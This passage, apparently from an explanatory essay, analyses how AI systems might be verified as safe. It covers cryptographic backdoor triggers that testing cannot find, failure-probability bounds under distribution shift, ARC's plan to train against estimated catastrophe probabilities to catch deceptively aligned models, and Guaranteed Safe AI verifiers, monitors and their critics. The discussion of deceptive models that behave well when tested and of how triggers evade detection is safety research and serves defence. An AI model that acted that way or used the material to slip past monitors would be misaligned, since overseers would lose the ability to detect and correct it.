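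With k = 256, a random input sets off the trigger with a probability of about 2⁻²⁵⁶, or 10⁻⁷⁷, so a tester will almost certainly never see the failure. If a triggering input exists, a complete verifier would have to invert the hash to find one. A verifier that is sound but not complete would return "unknown", because its bounds would soon allow both 0 and 1 for every bit of the hash. A buyer who insists on a proof would reject this model, along with many harmless ones.

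An estimator that treats the hash as random, as in the SHA-256 example, gives a failure probability of 2⁻ᵏ without finding any input. This estimate is right on average over all possible secret values, because the probabilities of the 2ᵏ possible hash values add up to 1 for any input distribution. It may still be wrong for the actual secret value, which perhaps no input produces. ARC's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (2024) gives a similar example. Half of the functions in some collection return 0 on all N inputs, the other half return 1 on a single input, and no fast method can tell the two kinds apart. The reasonable estimate of how often such a function returns 1 is 1/(2N), although the true answer is either 0 or 1/N.

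The estimate can also be far too low if someone chose the secret value with an input in mind. Suppose the value is the hash of a sentence that one user in a million types. The model then fails once in a million queries, about 10⁷¹ times the estimated rate. Sampling works better here, since three million real queries would expose the failure with 95% probability.

### From one input distribution to another

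A failure probability under one input distribution limits the failure probability under another if the two are similar enough. Let D be the distribution used in testing and D′ the one in real use, and suppose that no input is more than K times as likely under D′ as under D. Adding up the probabilities of all inputs x on which the model fails gives

Pr[failure under D′] = Σ D′(x) ≤ Σ K·D(x) = K × Pr[failure under D].

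A trigger with k = 40 has a failure probability of about 2⁻⁴⁰, or 9 × 10⁻¹³. At a billion queries a day, that is about one failure every three years. If the inputs then shift with K = 1,000, the probability is at most 9 × 10⁻¹⁰, or at most about 0.9 failures a day.

Ordinary changes in the world can make K much larger than 1,000. If real use consists entirely of a kind of input that has probability q in testing, K is at least 1/q. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) describes a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. If one test input in a billion looks like it came from 2032, K will be at least a billion when that year arrives, and a failure that testers would almost never have seen could happen on every query. Wu and Hilton say they study rare outputs because of such shifts.

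An attacker who knows a triggering input x can send it every time. Then D′(x) is 1, so K is at least 1/D(x). Since D(x) is at most the failure probability under D, the upper limit in the formula is at least 1, which is true of any probability and so guarantees nothing. Even an attacker who knows only the hash function and the secret value could find a triggering input for k = 40, since 2⁴⁰ attempts take about 18 minutes at a billion hashes a second.

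A failure probability of p can therefore protect only against shifts with K below 1/p, and only a probability of zero protects against every shift. If D gives every allowed input some positive probability, a failure probability of zero means that no allowed input causes a failure, which is a worst-case guarantee. A clean test record or a tiny estimate does not establish that the probability is exactly zero.

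### Training against an estimated probability

ARC nevertheless hopes to use estimates to make models safe in the worst case. In its 2024 post, ARC imagines a powerful AI engineering assistant that must never suggest anything that would cause large-scale harm. A second program, the *catastrophe detector*, tests whether a suggestion would cause such harm. Developers can use the detector in training, but it is too slow to run on every suggestion after release.

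The usual approach is adversarial training, in which a red team looks for inputs that cause catastrophic suggestions and trains the model until those inputs no longer cause them. But users may later try inputs the red team never considered, or search with more resources. The model might also be *deceptively aligned*, behaving well in training so that it can pursue other aims later. It would then try to avoid catastrophic suggestions whenever it suspected it was being tested.

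ARC proposes treating the red team's procedure for producing inputs as a distribution D. Even if the team never finds a catastrophic input, its procedure may have a small probability of producing one, and an estimator could approximate that probability from the model's structure. Training would then adjust D to raise the estimated probability of catastrophe and adjust the model to lower it.

ARC illustrates the advantage over sampling with a detector that reports a catastrophe only if three conditions all hold. Each has a probability of one in a million. If an analysis of the model shows that they are independent, the probability of all three is

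10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸.

Estimating the three probabilities separately takes about three million runs, whereas waiting to see all three conditions at once would take about 10¹⁸.

The estimate can be inaccurate and still be useful, as long as it distinguishes a deceptively aligned model from a benign one. ARC expects a deceptively aligned model to mistake a test for real use occasionally, so its probability of catastrophe under D should be higher than that of a benign model, which has no reason to take such complex and harmful actions. In the hash example, sampling gives 0 with or without the trigger, but an estimator that gives 2⁻²⁵⁶ for the model with the trigger and 0 for the model without it would distinguish them.

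### Correlated failures

Multiplying probabilities is risky when the conditions may have a common cause. Suppose that whenever the first of the three conditions holds, the second and third each hold one time in ten. The probability of all three is then 10⁻⁸, ten billion times the estimate. A million runs per condition are unlikely to reveal this, because each condition would occur only about once.

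ARC gives an example of how an estimator can miss a dependence entirely. The first layer of a network computes a complicated yes-or-no function h of the input, with "yes" and "no" equally common. The second layer computes h again and outputs 1 if the two answers agree. They always agree, so the output is always 1. But an estimator that models one layer at a time keeps no record of how the first answer arose, so it treats the answers as independent coin tosses and estimates the average output as 0.5. If h were replaced with a 256-bit hash, the estimate would be 2⁻²⁵⁶, although the output would still always be 1.

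ARC replies that the estimator should detect that both layers do the same computation and treat h as a single coin toss. This requires modeling all the layers together, which creates a new problem. If the model includes combinations of activations that no input can produce, a network that checks its own work will seem to fail checks that it always passes. But if the model is restricted to combinations that real inputs produce, the estimator can't give the reasonable answer of 1/(2N) in the earlier example without first determining whether a failing input exists. ARC suggests tracking summary figures, such as means and covariances, without requiring that any actual distribution have them.

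### Finding the explanations

The proposal also requires an explanation of how the trained model works. Accurate estimation is NP-hard in general, so ARC hopes only for estimates that are as well informed as the training process. For example, a model might act catastrophically when its input solves a certain 3-SAT formula with C clauses. A random assignment satisfies a clause with three different variables with probability 7/8, so the first estimate for the whole formula is (7/8)^C. This is the correct average over random formulas, but it may be far too low if training selected the formula for having many solutions. ARC hopes to correct this with the step-by-step updates during training described earlier.

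In a 2026 post, ARC gave another reason to watch the training. Most cryptographers believe that one can scramble any program so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing beyond its inputs and outputs. If someone did this to a network, nobody could recover its structure from the weights, but an observer could record that structure as it formed during training. This doesn't help a buyer who receives only the finished weights, as in the hash example.

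In *Competing with sampling*, ARC expects the explanations to be incomprehensible to people. No one knows whether gradient descent can find them. In *Returning to ARC*, Paul Christiano, ARC's executive director, argues that gradient descent may be able to explain what it has found, because mathematicians have found thousands of surprising patterns by hand and have reliably managed to explain them by hand. But he acknowledges in the comments that ARC can't yet fully explain even the simplest networks, and says it would be a huge milestone to explain those in AlgZoo, a collection of tiny trained networks. One of them has just 432 parameters.

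Training against an imperfect estimate also favours models for which the estimate is too low. One commenter asked why a model that games its tests wouldn't learn to game the explanations too. Christiano replied that behavioural tests can't distinguish two models that act alike in training, whereas an analysis of how they compute their answers could penalize the one that would act differently later. This is an advantage over testing, but it doesn't show that the analysis would be hard to fool.

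### Choosing the distribution

An estimate is useful only if D gives the dangerous inputs enough probability. ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* suggests making D wide enough to include every input the model might receive in use. The uniform distribution over all inputs of n bits does this, but it gives each input a probability of only 2⁻ⁿ. An attacker who picks one input therefore has a K of 2ⁿ. The estimate would have to distinguish a failure probability of 2⁻ⁿ from zero, which is the worst-case question again. Most of those inputs would also be gibberish, so training effort might be wasted on failures that never occur in practice.

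A model's misbehavior might also be triggered by an event that the red team can't imitate. ARC uses the example of RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number whose two prime factors nobody knows. A model could behave well until its input contains the factors, which it can check by multiplying them. No red team can write that input today, so ARC thinks D must be allowed to include distributions that nobody can sample from. "Prompts that contain the factors of RSA-2048" is a well-defined set, and an estimator that accounted for the multiplication check could predict that the model misbehaves on it. In the hash example, the estimate would similarly rise from 2⁻ᵏ to 1 on inputs whose hash equals the secret value. But the training process would still have to discover which condition to examine.

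ARC concedes that wider distributions and better red teams won't catch every such case. If a deceptive model has information about a particular input that it will receive later, the estimator needs the same information, and extracting information from a model is an unsolved problem.

For ordinary inputs, such as requests for homework help, ARC accepts that developers must learn the distribution from samples. It considers this safe because nobody has shaped nature to fool people, whereas training may have shaped the model to do so. The argument doesn't apply to inputs from an attacker, who is trying to fool the model.

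### Defining a catastrophe

The plan assumes that developers can build a good catastrophe detector. ARC would start with a weaker, trusted AI system, give it more time than the model has, let it query the model and run experiments, and have it flag anything it couldn't interpret. Such a detector can miss most catastrophes and still be useful. If it detects only one in a million, the estimated probability is a million times too low, but it may still be higher for a deceptive model than for a benign one. The detector fails if the model can identify a harmful action that the weaker system has no chance of recognizing. False alarms are also a problem, because they may be more common than a deceptive model's mistakes.

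In 2024, ARC gave lower priority to defining catastrophe because it thought it was more likely to fail at finding estimation methods. Its plan for strengthening the detector was *mechanistic anomaly detection*, which tries to tell whether an action looks harmless because it is harmless or because the model made it look that way. In the 2026 post, an ARC researcher writes that nobody has turned this idea into a precise conjecture and that the work has mostly been set aside for now. The researcher thinks the most neglected part of the agenda is the question of what to align a model to.

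A commenter on *Returning to ARC* doubts that even a complete account of a model's computation would settle whether an action counts as honest help or manipulation, because that depends on what people wanted and on the circumstances. Christiano would use the estimator to answer more concrete questions, such as how likely an incident is to look horribly wrong if someone investigated it. That probability should jump when a model starts trying to take control, unless the model can also deceive the investigators. For such cases, Christiano has some ideas about defining a property as the cause of what people observe, but calls them far from a complete story.

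### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, want guarantees about what an AI system does to the world, and argue that testing can't justify high confidence in powerful systems. Their extreme case is a model with a backdoor that is cryptographically hard to detect without knowing the trigger. They also point out that test results depend on the test conditions. For example, a self-driving car may cover a million miles without trouble, but people may drive more aggressively around such cars once they get used to them.

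Their alternative has three parts:

- A *world model* describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, including what is uncertain.
- A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable.
- A *verifier* produces a guarantee, which others can check, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

The guarantee may be a proof that the system always meets the specification, or a proved upper limit on the probability that it doesn't. Dalrymple and colleagues also accept an estimate of such a limit that is certain to become correct as computing time grows, though it could be wrong at any moment.

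*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by a co-author of the original paper, explains that a powerful AI's outputs would have to pass the verifier before they could affect the world. The verifier checks each proposed action whatever the input was, so the check doesn't depend on finding the input that sets off a hidden trigger. *Containment Verification* (2026) offers a machine-checked guarantee that covers every action an AI could output, assuming the events in its formal model match the software's real effects.

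The hard part is then describing the world. Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) argues that proofs can apply only to simplified and uncertain descriptions of it. For the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars, the guarantee was that the onboard software would run as designed, and it did not cover the landing itself or even a short circuit in the computer. Astrée's proofs about airliners have the same limit. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds says of the proposal that "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit". Someone still has to show that the world model matches the world, and Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend that effort working out directly what could go wrong.

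The reply to both critics is that a world model can be sound without being exact. The model may predict only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees, and a proof based on that prediction is valid if the prediction is true. This is over-approximation applied to the world instead of a program. The response also proposes safeguards in case the model is wrong. A monitor can compare observations with the model's predictions and switch to a simpler backup system when they disagree. Guarantees can cover short periods, after which the system must pass verification again or shut down. In one design, the verifier only has to show that the backup could still bring the system to safety after the next step or two.

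These safeguards make sense for a machine with a safe state to return to, but they are less convincing for a system that talks to people. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asked how anyone would produce a sound over-approximation of human psychology. An over-approximation that was certain to be sound would have to allow almost any reaction to any message, so the verifier would reject nearly everything the system could say. Another comment calls it "risible" to claim that useful over-approximations are feasible, and adds that monitoring is an excellent idea but would be pointless if the guarantee were real. That last claim is too strong, because the guarantee depends on the world model and monitoring can check that model, although it may detect an error only after the harm has begun.

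The response argues that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that this one at least states them so that others can examine them. It also predicts that AI tools will make world models much easier to build. It cites a table-tennis robot from Google DeepMind that learned entirely in simulation. The hardest part to simulate was the contact between the ball and the soft rubber of the bat, but an approximation with three extra springs was good enough for the robot to beat most people. The example shows that a simple model can be useful, but it doesn't show that such a model can support a guarantee, because the approximation has no proved limit on its error.

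Progress since then has been partial. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably Beyond Static Environments* (2026) still presents learned, formally analysable world models as a vision. It cites some early results, including learned models with measurable error and methods that improve an agent's behaviour with a safety guarantee. Yu (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, surveys 163 works and concludes that accurate predictions alone don't make a world model safe, because errors in observation, memory, planning or control can still lead to unsafe decisions.

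Software is a more promising setting because its rules are already formal. One commenter who considers most of the proposal early-stage or essentially vaporware still thinks AI could help improve software security.
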